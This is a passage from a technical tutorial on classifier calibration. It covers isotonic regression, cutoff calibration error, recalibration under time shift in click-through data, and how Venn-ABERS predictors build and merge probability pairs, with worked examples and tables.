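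Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that no recalibration method with one-to-one maps can guarantee, for every distribution, an ECE that goes to zero. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, added a version for finite samples of size n. If the labels are truly noisy, a method that guarantees a low ECE for every distribution must usually return a function that takes at most n² different values on nearly all cases. Isotonic regression meets this condition, but centred isotonic regression and Resin's interpolation violate it by replacing the flat stretches with slopes, so they lose the assumption-free guarantee.

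The theorem rules out a guarantee for all distributions, but Platt scaling can still be well calibrated in a particular application. It will be if the true curve is a sigmoid; otherwise, more data may not help. The 2025 paper gives an example with only four scores (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

### Cutoff calibration error

The 2025 paper's answer to the trouble with ECE is a different measure. *Cutoff calibration error* checks calibration over ranges of probability and reports the worst range:

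cutoff calibration error = max over intervals I of | E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I}] |.

Here 1{f(X) ∈ I} is 1 if the stated probability lies in the interval I and 0 otherwise. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, the smallest number that no interval exceeds. The four emails from the first section have probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and labels 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the differences (label minus probability) are 0.4, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The interval with the largest total in absolute value contains only the second email, so the estimate is 0.7/4 = 0.175. This estimate doesn't depend on a choice of bins, which greatly changed the ECE of the same emails.

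Cutoff calibration error is never larger than the true ECE, and unlike the ECE it can be estimated reliably for any classifier. Suppose a false positive has a loss of τ and a missed positive a loss of 1 − τ, so that acting is worthwhile when the probability is above τ. The average loss from acting on the stated probabilities then exceeds that of their best non-decreasing adjustment by at most twice the cutoff calibration error. A low ECE gives a stronger guarantee because it covers every adjustment, including ones that rise and fall. Rossellini and colleagues argue that the restriction to non-decreasing adjustments matters little, since nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

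For n calibration cases drawn independently from any distribution, the cutoff calibration error of an isotonic fit on new data is at most about 35/√n, with 95% confidence. The bound is 0.35 for 10,000 cases, 0.11 for 100,000 and 0.035 for a million. Cutoff calibration error is easier to control than the ECE because errors in neighbouring blocks partly cancel when a range covers both. Platt scaling has no comparable bound, as the four-score example again shows.

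| Measure on new data | Condition, besides independent draws | Rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Labels are 0 or 1 | n^(−1/6) × √(log n) | More than 64 times as much |
| ECE | The true curve has finite total variation | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| Cutoff calibration error | None | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |

### Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1

None of these bounds limits the log loss, which is infinite if the fit assigns probability 1 to a new case that turns out to be negative. If the ten highest-scoring calibration cases are all positive, isotonic regression assigns them a probability of 1. But a true rate of 0.9 would produce ten positives in a row 35% of the time, and a rate of 0.74 would do so 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.99 at the same 5% level would take 299 positives in a row.

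If an isotonic fit assigns probability 1 to a block where the true positive rate is 0.9, and 50 new cases fall in that block, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them is negative. One such case makes the log loss over the whole test set infinite. The Brier score is barely affected, averaging 0.10 on cases in the block, compared with 0.09 for the correct probability of 0.9.

A larger calibration set shrinks the region with probability 1 but seldom removes it. The region begins above the highest-scoring negative in the calibration set. If the calibration set has 500 negatives and the test set has 1,000, the highest-scoring of these 1,500 negatives has a two in three chance of being a test case. If it is, and a calibration positive lies between it and the highest calibration negative, the fit gives it a probability of 1 and the log loss is infinite. The same can happen to a positive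 at the bottom of the range, where the fit gives a probability of 0. The expected log loss of plain isotonic regression on new data is therefore infinite at any sample size, as long as a negative has some chance of landing in the top block or a positive in the bottom block. Clipping keeps the log loss finite, and so does a Venn-ABERS predictor, which adds the new case to the fit with each possible label.

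### How much calibration data

The usual rule of thumb, that isotonic regression needs about 1,000 calibration cases, goes back to *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005). In its experiments, isotonic regression matched or beat Platt scaling once the calibration set had more than roughly 1,000 cases, although the crossover depended on the classifier. The paper also found that boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, push probabilities away from 0 and 1 in a sigmoid-shaped pattern. Platt scaling assumes such a shape and estimates only two numbers, so it should need fewer cases there. *Getting More Out of Small Data Sets* (2018) also warns that isotonic regression may overfit when data are scarce.

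The rule is based on the total number of cases, but when one class is rare, the number of cases in that class matters more. If 1% of cases are positive, a calibration set of 1,000 has only about ten positives to fit the whole curve. If the 200 lowest-scoring cases have a true positive rate of 1%, there is a 13% chance that none of them are positive, and isotonic regression then gives them all a probability of 0.

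Reusing the classifier's training data does not make up for a shortage of calibration data. A flexible classifier may rank every positive in its training data above every negative. PAV then returns two blocks with values 0 and 1, and new cases get one of these two probabilities, or something in between if their score falls in the gap between the blocks.

*Cross-calibration* uses every case for both training and calibration. In the simpler version by van der Laan and colleagues, the user splits the data into several parts and trains one model per part on all the others. Each model scores only the part it has not seen, and the user fits a single isotonic regression to all the scores. The fitted curve calibrates each model's score for a new case, and the final prediction is the median of the results. The method uses the median because an average of calibrated predictions can be uncalibrated.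 For a median of k predictions, the squared calibration error is at most k times the sum of the individual predictions' squared calibration errors. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 cases, cross-calibration had clearly lower calibration error and squared error than holding out a calibration set.

### When the new cases come from a different day

Every guarantee above assumes that the calibration set and the new cases come from the same distribution, but in many applications they come from different times. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, measured the effect on click-through rates (CTR), the chance that a person clicks on an ad, using 40 million ad displays from ten days in October 2014. About 17% of the displays led to a click.

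Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks on five days of data and tested them on each of the next four days, then moved the training window by one day and repeated this. Before each test day, Liu refitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the latest six hours of data. This gave 48 combinations of model, test day, training window and recalibration method. Recalibration raised the ECE in 16 of them. When Liu repeated the experiment twice with other random seeds, it raised the ECE in 14 and 17.

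ECE rose most for the logistic regression on the fourth test day, from 0.0054 to 0.0112 (107%) with Platt scaling and to 0.0100 (85%) with isotonic regression. In the best setting, isotonic regression cut the ECE of a neural network by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038.

The likely cause of the failures is a mismatch between the six-hour slice used for fitting and the day that followed. Too little data cannot explain them, since each slice held between 620,000 and a million displays. In the worst setting, the model's predictions were too low by 0.0071 on average during the slice, but too high by 0.0031 on the test day. The fitted curve therefore raised probabilities that were already too high. One rule predicts harm when correcting for the slice's average error would increase the average error on the test day. With the original seed, this rule classified 42 of the 48 settings correctly, against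 32 for the guess that recalibration never does harm. The rule classified 46 correctly with the second seed, but only 33 with the third, against 31 for the guess. The rule cannot be used in advance because it needs the test day's labels.

Longer slices helped up to about twelve hours. With the first test day of each window left out, six-hour slices did harm in 13 to 17 of 36 settings, depending on the seed, twelve-hour slices in 3 to 5, and 24-hour slices in 9 to 11. The span of time mattered more than the number of displays. A sample of about 93,000 displays spread over twelve hours achieved 88% of the improvement that the full twelve hours gave over a single hour. The age of the data alone did not explain the pattern. Six-hour slices that ended six hours before the test day did harm in 8 settings, compared with 13 for the most recent ones.

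The uncalibrated models in this study had ECEs of only about 0.01 or less, and in a simulated ad auction recalibration changed profits by only −0.21% to +0.26%. All the data come from one log, and the two training windows overlap, so the share of one third may not carry over to other applications. However, Liu cites earlier work that supports the direction of the finding. Pan and colleagues split the same log by date and found that both methods made calibration worse.

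An isotonic fit can become miscalibrated when the mix of scores changes, even if the true probability at each score stays the same. For example, if a block covers two equally common scores with true rates of 0.3 and 0.5, both get 0.4. If the higher score later makes up 80% of the cases in the block, the true rate there rises to 0.46, but the fit still predicts 0.4. Longer blocks are more exposed to this because they average over a wider range of scores.

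## How a Venn-ABERS predictor produces a pair of probabilities

An isotonic fit is always calibrated on the cases used to fit it, but may not be on new ones. A Venn-ABERS predictor therefore includes the new case in the fit. Because that case's label is unknown, the predictor fits the curve twice, once with each possible label, and reports the new case's probability from each fit.

### Venn prediction

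Venn-ABERS predictors are a type of Venn predictor. A Venn predictor uses a rule to sort any collection of labelled cases into groups. The rule may use the scores and the labels, but not the order in which the cases arrived. To forecast a new case, the predictor adds it to the known cases with the label 0, sorts them all into groups, and computes the share of positives in the new case's group. It then does the same with the label 1. The two shares are the *probability pair*, p0 and p1.

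Suppose the rule puts scores above one half in one group and all other scores in another. In the ten-case example, five cases score above one half and four of them are positive. A new case with a score of 0.72 joins that group, so p0 is 4/6 and p1 is 5/6. Both are estimates of the probability that the new case is positive, but p0 is calculated with that case labelled negative and p1 with it labelled positive.

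Whether the pair is useful depends on the grouping rule. If the rule puts all cases in one group, every new case gets 5/11 and 6/11, whatever its score. If it puts each case in a separate group, every new case gets 0 and 1 because it is alone in its group. Van der Laan and Alaa use these two extremes to show that a Venn predictor can be useless even when its guarantee holds.

### Isotonic blocks as the groups

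A Venn-ABERS predictor leaves the grouping to isotonic regression. Two cases belong to the same group if the fit gives them the same value. That value is the share of positives among them, so the predictor can read p0 and p1 directly from the two fits. Vovk and colleagues call the following procedure the *inductive* Venn-ABERS predictor:

1. Split the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set.
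2. Train the classifier on the training set.
3. Compute the scores of the calibration cases.
4. For a new case with score s, add the pair (s, 0) to the calibration set and run isotonic regression. The fitted value at s is p0.
5. Change the added label to 1 and run isotonic regression again. The fitted value at s is now p1.

In the ten-case example, a test score of 0.72 falls between a positive case at 0.65 and a negative one at 0.75. If the test case is labeled 0, the four cases from 0.55 to 0.75 have the labels 1, 1, 0, 0. PAV pools all four, so p0 is 0.50. If the test case is labeled 1, their labels are 1, 1, 1, 0. PAV pools all four again, so p1 is 0.75.

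A test score of 0.98 is higher than every calibration score. If the case is labeled 1, it extends the run of positives at the top, and p1 is 1. If it is labeled 0, it is out of order with the two positives just below it, so PAV pools the three cases at 2/3. The next block down has the same value, so the combined group has six cases and four positives, and p0 is 2/3. The pair is therefore 2/3 and 1. Plain isotonic regression would have given this case a probability of 1.

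The ten calibration cases determine the pair for every possible score:

| Test score | p0 | p1 | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
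| Above 0.95 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |

Unlike plain isotonic regression, a Venn-ABERS predictor needs no rule for scores that fall between two calibration scores, because the test score is one of the fitted points. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the fitted values at those points are unique.

In the inductive version, p0 is always smaller than p1. p0 can never be 1, because the new case counts as a negative in its group, and p1 can never be 0. Under the exact limits that Vovk and colleagues give, p1 is at least 1/(5 + 1) when the calibration set has 5 negatives, and p0 is at most 1 − 1/(5 + 1) when it has 5 positives. The pair can still include a 0 or a 1, as the table shows, but the member that matches the true label never gives that label probability 0. The usual formulas for merging the pair into one number also never produce 0 or 1.

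### The guarantee and its proof

Let P be the member of the pair that matches the true label: p1 if the new case turns out to be positive, and p0 if it turns out to be negative. Vovk and Petej proved that if the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from one distribution, P is perfectly calibrated:

P(Y = 1 | P = p) = p for every value p.

The result holds for all Venn predictors, with any classifier and any calibration set size. Isotonic regression alone has no such guarantee for finite samples.

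The ten-case example is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the new case at 0.72 is in fact negative. Adding it with its true label makes eleven labelled cases, which the isotonic fit sorts into groups with the values 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The eleven cases are independent draws from one distribution, so if we don't know which one was new, each is equally likely to have been the new one.

Whichever of the eleven cases is the new one, adding it to the other ten with its true label produces the same eleven cases and therefore the same groups. So P is 1/2 exactly when the new case is one of the four in the group with the value 1/2. Two of those four are positive, so when P is 1/2, the chance that the new case is positive is 2/4, or 1/2. The same argument applies to the other groups and to any other set of eleven cases.

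The proof uses the fact that each fitted value is the share of positives in its group. It also assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that all orders of them are equally likely. This condition is slightly weaker than independence, and Angelopoulos and colleagues state the guarantee under it.

Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025) generalized the argument in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*. Any method that is calibrated on the data it is fitted to can be run once for each outcome a new case might have, with the new case and that outcome included in the data. The resulting set of forecasts for the new case contains a calibrated one.

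The theorem implies that the overall share of positives lies between the average of p0 and the average of p1, which is easier to check than the theorem itself. If 30% of all emails are spam, a Venn-ABERS predictor's average p0 over many calibration sets and new emails cannot be 0.35.

Vovk and Petej also proved that, under mild conditions, essentially only Venn predictors give this guarantee. If a method reports a set of probabilities, ignores the order of its training data, and always includes a calibrated probability that a rule also ignoring the order could pick out, then its set must contain both probabilities from some Venn predictor's pair, possibly along with others.

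The condition about order is necessary. With ten training cases, a method could discard the first case and apply the single-group Venn predictor to the other nine. If five of the ten cases are positive, it outputs 0.5 and 0.6 when the first case is negative, and 0.4 and 0.5 when the first case is positive. This method is calibrated, but the two pairs share only the value 0.5. An order-free predictor whose outputs are always contained in this method's outputs could therefore output only 0.5 here, which no Venn predictor does. The exception has no practical value, since the order of independent draws carries no information.

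### What the guarantee leaves open

The user doesn't know which probability in the pair is the calibrated one, because that depends on the label being predicted.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the true probability lies between p0 and p1, although it is often read that way. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, says the interval is "guaranteed to contain the true probability" when the data are independent draws. This claim is false in two ways.

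The pair may not contain the probability that fits an individual case. Suppose that half the emails with a certain score come from strangers and are spam 90% of the time, while the other half come from known senders and are spam 50% of the time. With plenty of calibration data, both kinds get a pair close to 0.7, which contains neither 0.9 nor 0.5. No method that uses only the score could distinguish the two kinds.

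The interval can also fail to contain the average rate of positives in a group of identical cases. Suppose a Venn predictor uses a group fixed in advance, every case in the group has an even chance of being positive, and the calibration set has 100 cases in the group. If k of them are positive, the pair is k/101 and (k + 1)/101. The interval contains 0.5 only when k is 50, which happens in 8% of samples.

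The theorem still holds in this example because the choice between the two members uses the label. The member that matches the true label is 61/101, or about 0.604, if 60 calibration cases were positive and the new case is positive, or if 61 were positive and the new case is negative. A sample with 60 positives is 61/40 times as likely as one with 61. The new case is equally likely to be positive or negative, so among the cases where the matching member is 61/101, a fraction 61/101 are positive. But a user sees the pair before the label, and both members are about 0.6 even though the new case has an even chance of being positive.

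Van der Laan and Alaa describe this limitation as the difference between *marginal* and *conditional* calibration. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over all the calibration sets that might have occurred. A user has only one, and if 60 of its 100 cases happened to be positive, every later case in the group gets a probability that is too high. Conditional calibration holds for the calibration set the user actually has, but it comes only with more data. Both isotonic fits behind the pair approach it at the same rate as ordinary isotonic regression.

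### Full, simplified and inductive versions

Vovk and Petej's original method, now often called the full version, uses the whole training set for both training and calibration. It adds the new case to this set with the label 0, retrains the classifier, recomputes every score and runs isotonic regression on the scores and labels. It then repeats these steps with the label 1. Every case, including the new one, helps train the classifier that scores it, so the cases remain interchangeable and the guarantee holds. Because the scores change between the two runs, p0 is not always smaller than p1.

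The full version uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it trains the classifier twice for each new case, so making predictions for 1,000 emails takes 2,000 rounds of training. Because it takes so much computation, Vovk and Petej repeated their experiments with the full version only 16 times, compared with 100 times for the other methods.

Vovk and Petej describe a *simplified* version, which trains the classifier once on all the known cases and adds the new case only at the isotonic step. They prove that this version can lose the guarantee. Their counterexample has one feature x, which is as often above zero as below. Two thirds of the cases with x above zero are positive, as are one third of the others, so half of all cases are positive. The classifier gives the cases it has trained on a score of 1 if x is above zero and 0 if it is below, and gives any case it has not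 seen a score of 2. Every new case therefore scores above all the known ones. Its p1 is 1, and its p0 is about 2/3, because with the label 0 it pools with the known cases at score 1. The true overall share of positive cases, one half, lies outside the interval.

Vovk and Petej admit that this classifier is artificial, and they hoped the simplified version would be nearly valid in practice. The weakness is still real, because any classifier that treats its training cases differently from new ones breaks the symmetry the proof depends on.

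The inductive version restores the symmetry by splitting the data. Training uses neither the calibration cases nor the new case, so the classifier scores them all in the same way. Splitting leaves fewer cases for training, and Vovk and colleagues reduce this loss with a cross version. Like cross-calibration, it uses each part of the data in turn for calibration, then merges the resulting pairs into one probability. The merged probability no longer has the formal guarantee.

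### Computing the pair quickly

The inductive algorithm as stated runs PAV twice on the whole calibration set for every new case, which would be slow with a million calibration cases. These repeated runs are unnecessary because a new case affects the fit only through its position among the calibration scores, and k distinct scores leave only k + 1 gaps where it can fall. Vovk and colleagues compute p0 and p1 for all the gaps in advance, as in the table for the ten-case example.

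They do this with the cumulative sum diagram, where the slopes of the taut string give the fitted values. To find p1 for scores below all the others, they put the new case at the far left with the label 1, which adds the point (−1, −1) to the diagram. In the ten-case example, the string leaves this point with a slope of 1/3, which is p1 for scores below 0.05. They then swap the new case with the calibration case on its right. The swap moves only one point, from (0, 0) to (0, −1), and the string's slope over the new case becomes 2/5, which is p1 for scores between 0.05 and 0.15.

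The algorithm repeats the swap until the new case reaches the far right, which gives p1 for every gap. It repairs the string after each swap instead of rebuilding it, so the sweep takes time proportional to k. A second sweep, from right to left with the label 0, gives p0. If a new score equals a calibration score, p1 is the value for the gap on its left and p0 is the value for the gap on its right.

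The only other preparation is sorting the scores. A binary search then finds the right gap for each new case in about log₂ k comparisons, or 20 for a million calibration cases.

Venn-ABERS still adds noticeable overhead in practice. Across 21 classifiers, Manokhin and Grønhaug found that it raised the processor time for predictions by 139.5% on average, compared with 47.1% for Platt scaling and almost no change for isotonic regression. These are averages of relative changes, so a classifier that takes almost no time to run can greatly increase them.

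### What the interval width tells the user

Often the new case joins the same block whichever label it gets. If this block has N cases, including the new one, changing the label changes the number of positives by one, so the interval width is 1/N. The case with a score of 0.72 ends up in a block of four, so the width is 1/4. The interval is wider where the label decides which block the new case joins. A case with a score of 0.52 joins the block below, with a value of 0.25, if it is labeled negative, and the block above, with a value of 0.75, if it is labeled positive.

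In *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, van der Laan and Alaa (2024) describe the width of the interval as the sensitivity of isotonic regression to one added case. A width close to 1 means that a single label can move the fitted value across almost the whole range, a sign of severe overfitting. They also note that with n calibration cases, blocks typically contain on the order of n^(2/3) cases. The width should therefore shrink roughly like n^(−2/3), so a thousand times more calibration data should make the interval about a hundred times narrower.

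The interval between p0 and p1 is much narrower than an error bar. In the group of 100 calibration cases with an even chance of being positive, its width is always 1/101, or about 0.01. But p0 and p1 are each about 0.04 away from the true rate on average, because the share of positives varies from sample to sample. As a block grows, the width falls like 1/N, while the sampling error falls only like 1/√N. Vovk and Petej suggest that if the two probabilities tend to be close, both should be well calibrated. This holds for large blocks, where the width and the sampling error are both small, but the width does not limit the calibration error.

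The width is more useful as a relative measure, since it shows where calibration data are thin. Allen and colleagues argue this for a version of the method that forecasts whole probability distributions. They distinguish the randomness of the outcome from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the forecast itself that comes from limited knowledge. Other methods of this kind give the same width to every new case, or to every new case in the same bin. With isotonic regression, the width depends on how often similar cases have occurred before, so a forecast for unusual conditions has a wider band.

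The interval can be narrow even when the outcome is very uncertain. A pair of 0.49 and 0.51 means that one more label would hardly change the forecast, but the forecast probability is still close to one half.

In the full version, the width also depends on the classifier. A very flexible classifier's score for the new case can change substantially when the added label changes, so p0 and p1 may stay far apart even with a large data set. Vovk and Petej count this as an advantage, because users rarely know in advance how flexible a classifier is relative to the amount of data. The inductive version lacks this advantage because it trains the classifier only once, so the width reflects only the isotonic step.

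### Beyond yes-or-no outcomes

The same idea works when the outcome is a number, such as a patient's medical costs. A model that predicts the number replaces the classifier, and *calibrated* means that the average outcome among cases with the prediction v is v. The new case now has many possible outcomes, but van der Laan and Alaa show that trying two is enough to find the range. Raising a label never lowers an isotonic fit, so the smallest possible outcome gives the lower end and the largest gives the upper end. The set of fitted values includes the one for the true outcome, which is perfectly calibrated for the same reason as before.

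The interval for a calibrated prediction is for the average outcome, and individual outcomes can vary much more. If patients with a certain prediction have costs between $1,000 and $50,000, the interval for their average cost may be only a few hundred dollars wide. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* therefore adds an interval for the outcome, using *conformal prediction*, which measures past errors and builds an interval that covers a chosen share of outcomes. The errors come from cases with the same recalibrated prediction, so the coverage holds for each value of the prediction as well as overall.

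In 2025, van der Laan and Alaa extended the method from squared error to other losses, each of which has its own kind of calibration. With the quantile loss, for example, a prediction of the 90% quantile is calibrated if 90% of the outcomes given that prediction are at or below it. The procedure still refits for each possible outcome, and the resulting set contains a perfectly calibrated prediction.

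The quantile version was tested on six data sets, with intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes. The uncalibrated intervals covered between 71% and 86%, and the Venn-ABERS intervals covered 90% on all six. Among cases with the same prediction, the average shortfall in coverage was between 0.053 and 0.20 for the uncalibrated intervals, between 0.017 and 0.035 for Venn-ABERS, and between 0.020 and 0.037 for conformalized quantile regression, an established alternative.

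Outcomes without known limits are harder to handle because there is no smallest or largest label to try. Allowing infinite labels would stretch the interval from minus infinity to infinity. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) solves this by capping the new label, so that any value below the m-th smallest or above the m-th largest calibration label is replaced by that limit. The guarantee is for the capped label, which equals the real one with probability at least 1 − 2m/(k + 1) for k calibration cases. With 800 cases, this probability is 99.75% for m = 1 and 97.5% for m = 10.

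The cap greatly affects the width when the data contain outliers. In a simulation where 1% of the labels had very large errors, the average width fell from 0.392 standard deviations of the label for m = 1 to 0.126 for m = 10.

Petej and Vovk also tested whether this recalibration improves ordinary predictions, by merging the intervals into single numbers and comparing them with the original predictions of seven standard regression methods on eleven kinds of synthetic data. With 10,000 examples, the error averaged over the seven methods fell on all eleven kinds. Much of the gain came from Lasso and Elastic Net, which shrink their predictions towards the mean, a distortion that recalibration can correct. Plain linear regression often became slightly worse. On one data set, the error of a random forest rose from 6.6 to 47.3, probably because a stepped curve was too coarse for predictions that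 were already very accurate. With 1,000 examples the results were mixed or worse, and Petej and Vovk concede that the improvement was smaller than they had hoped.

### Using the pair without the guarantee

Some applications violate the theorem's assumption. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (August 2026), Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti predict whether a highway driver is about to change lanes. Their data are drone recordings at 25 frames per second, and successive frames of the same car are strongly dependent. They state that the guarantees of Venn-ABERS are therefore "not strictly applicable", but they still use the interval as a signal of uncertainty.

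Dependence between calibration examples can make the interval misleadingly narrow. If a calibration block contained 100 frames from only four cars, the interval would be about 0.01 wide, as if each frame showed a different driver, though the evidence would be closer to that from four drivers.

The study tested two models, one based on a mixture of normal distributions and one on boosted trees. Merging the pair into one probability lowered the ECE from 0.093 to 0.041 for the first model and from 0.056 to 0.034 for the second. Plain isotonic regression lowered it further, to 0.036 and 0.022. Venn-ABERS took 1.15 milliseconds per frame, far longer than the models took but well within the 40 milliseconds between frames.

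The average interval widths were 0.033 and 0.031. Kılınç and colleagues interpret a wide interval as a sign that the model is uncertain about the true label, which confuses uncertainty about the outcome with uncertainty about the forecast. If a driver's pair is 0.49 and 0.51, the interval is narrow, but the driver is about as likely to change lanes as not. The averages also cannot show whether forecasts with wide intervals were worse than the rest, which would need to be checked before a planning system could use the width as a warning.

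## Turning the pair into one number, and the pull towards underconfidence

A user who deletes every email whose spam probability exceeds 0.8 needs one probability per email, and so do the Brier score and the log loss. Vovk and Petej intended their merging rules only for comparing methods by these losses. They do not recommend replacing the pair with one number when making predictions, because the gap between the two probabilities indicates how uncertain the prediction is. Most applications merge the pair anyway, and the usual rules pull the merged probability towards one half.

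### Equal extra loss under either label

The user doesn't know which member of the pair matches the true label, so a single number p may have a higher loss than the matching member. Vovk and Petej choose the p that minimizes the larger of the two possible extra losses.

Under log loss, the extra loss is ln(p1/p) if the case turns out positive and ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p)) if it turns out negative. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

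p1/p = (1 − p0)/(1 − p), which gives p = p1/(1 − p0 + p1).

In the ten-case example, a test score of 0.72 has the pair 0.50 and 0.75, so the merged probability is 0.75/1.25 = 0.60. The extra loss is ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.223 for a positive case and ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.223 for a negative one. In general it is ln(1 + d), where d is the interval width. The rule can also be read as giving the positive label a weight of p1 and the negative label a weight of 1 − p0, then dividing each by their sum, 1 + d, to get probabilities.

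Under the Brier score, the extra loss is (1 − p)² − (1 − p1)² for a positive case and p² − p0² for a negative one. The squares of p cancel when the two are set equal, which leaves

p = p1 + p0²/2 − p1²/2.

For the same pair this gives 0.594. Plain isotonic regression gives a score of 0.72 a probability of 0.667.

### What merging gives up

The validity theorem covers only the member of the pair that matches the true label. A merged probability lies strictly between the two members, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For example, suppose 90% of emails are spam and a Venn predictor puts all emails in one group, with eight calibration cases. Averaged over many calibration sets, p0 is 0.80 and p1 is 0.911. The interval between these averages contains 0.9, as the theorem requires, but the merged probability averages only 0.82.

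Ballinari and Bearth (2025), in *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, accept that the guarantee no longer holds for the merged probability, but argue that it stays almost perfectly calibrated when p0 and p1 are close. However, sampling error can move both p0 and p1 away from the true rate in the same direction, so every value between them can be wrong even when they are close.

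### The size of the pull

Write m for the midpoint of the pair. Both rules then turn out to be averages of m and one half:

log-loss rule: p = m · 1/(1 + d) + ½ · d/(1 + d)

Brier rule: p = m · (1 − d) + ½ · d.

In the example, m is 0.625 and d is 0.25, so the log-loss rule gives one half a weight of 0.2 and the Brier rule gives it a weight of 0.25. The Brier rule's weight is always larger, but only by d²/(1 + d), or about 0.0001 for an interval 0.01 wide. Vovk and colleagues found virtually identical results with either rule.

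With ten calibration cases the pull is large:

| Test score | Plain isotonic regression | Merged, log-loss rule | Merged, Brier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
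| 0.85 to 0.95 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Above 0.95 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Someone who acts only when the probability is above 0.8 would never act on these merged probabilities, but would act on the isotonic fit for every score above 0.85.

The log-loss rule has an especially simple form when the new case joins the same block under either label. If that block has N calibration cases, a of them positive, the pair is a/(N + 1) and (a + 1)/(N + 1), and the merged probability is

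(a + 1)/(N + 2).

This is the share of positives in the block after adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative. The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the same formula, now called the rule of succession, for the chance that an event will happen again after happening a times in N trials. The block around 0.72 has three calibration cases, two of them positive, so the merged probability is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 3/5.

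By the formula, if the true rate in a fixed block of N cases is q, the merged probability is off by (1 − 2q)/(N + 2) on average, always towards one half. For q = 0.9, this pull is 0.067 with ten cases in the block, 0.008 with 100 and 0.0008 with 1,000. With 100 cases, random variation in the share of positives is typically 0.03, about four times the pull. The average interval in the lane-change study was 0.033 wide. A pair of that width with a midpoint of 0.95 merges to 0.936.

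### The top of the range

The pull matters most where the classifier is most certain. Suppose the K highest-scoring calibration cases are all positive and a new case scores above them. If the new case is labelled 1, it extends the run, so p1 is 1. If it is labelled 0, it pools with the run, so p0 is K/(K + 1), as long as the share of positives in the block below is no higher than that. The merged probability is then (K + 1)/(K + 2), which is again Laplace's rule. For K = 10 it is 0.917, whereas isotonic regression gives 1.

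If the true rate for such cases is 0.99, the merged probability of 0.917 is underconfident by 0.073, and isotonic regression's estimate of 1 is closer. If the true rate is 0.9, the merged probability is too high by only 0.017, while isotonic regression's estimate is too high by 0.10. Isotonic regression has the better expected Brier score only when the true rate exceeds 0.958, the midpoint of the two estimates. Under expected log loss, the merged probability is better unless the true rate is exactly 1.

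Ten positives in a row are not enough to tell which case applies, so the answer depends on what we believed about the true rate beforehand. Laplace's rule gives the right average if every rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. That is a poor assumption for the top scores of a strong classifier, where the true rates are usually close to 1, and a safer one for a weak classifier or a new application.

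A stray negative further down need not lower the merged probability much. If the calibration set has ten positives at the top, then one negative, then 89 more positives, isotonic regression with the new case labelled 0 pools it with all 100 calibration cases, so p0 is 99/101 and the merged probability is 0.981.

Vovk and colleagues also prove that the log-loss rule always gives a probability between 1/(k₋ + 2) and 1 − 1/(k₊ + 2), where k₋ and k₊ are the numbers of negatives and positives in the calibration set. With 50 calibration positives, no email can get a spam probability above 0.981. Platt scaling in its recommended form has the same limits, because it fits the sigmoid to targets of (k₊ + 1)/(k₊ + 2) and 1/(k₋ + 2) instead of 1 and 0. For plain isotonic regression, a reviewer of the paper by Vovk and colleagues suggested a lighter remedy, which adds one made-up negative above all the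 scores and one made-up positive below them. A top block of ten positives then gets 10/11, or 0.909, and the middle blocks usually don't change.

The earlier test of the isotonic fit on new cases used a perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores. With that classifier and the same ten calibration cases, isotonic regression is overconfident by 0.05 on average, while the merged probabilities are underconfident by 0.106. The merged probabilities have a worse Brier score on new cases, 0.185 against 0.177, but a better log loss, 0.556 against infinity.

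### Merging across folds

The cross version of Venn-ABERS uses K parts of the data, called folds, in turn for calibration, so every new case gets K pairs. Vovk and colleagues merge them by the same principle as before, this time equalising the total extra loss over all K pairs. The result is

p = GM(p1)/(GM(1 − p0) + GM(p1)),

where GM is the geometric mean over the folds, the K-th root of the product. With one fold it reduces to the earlier rule.

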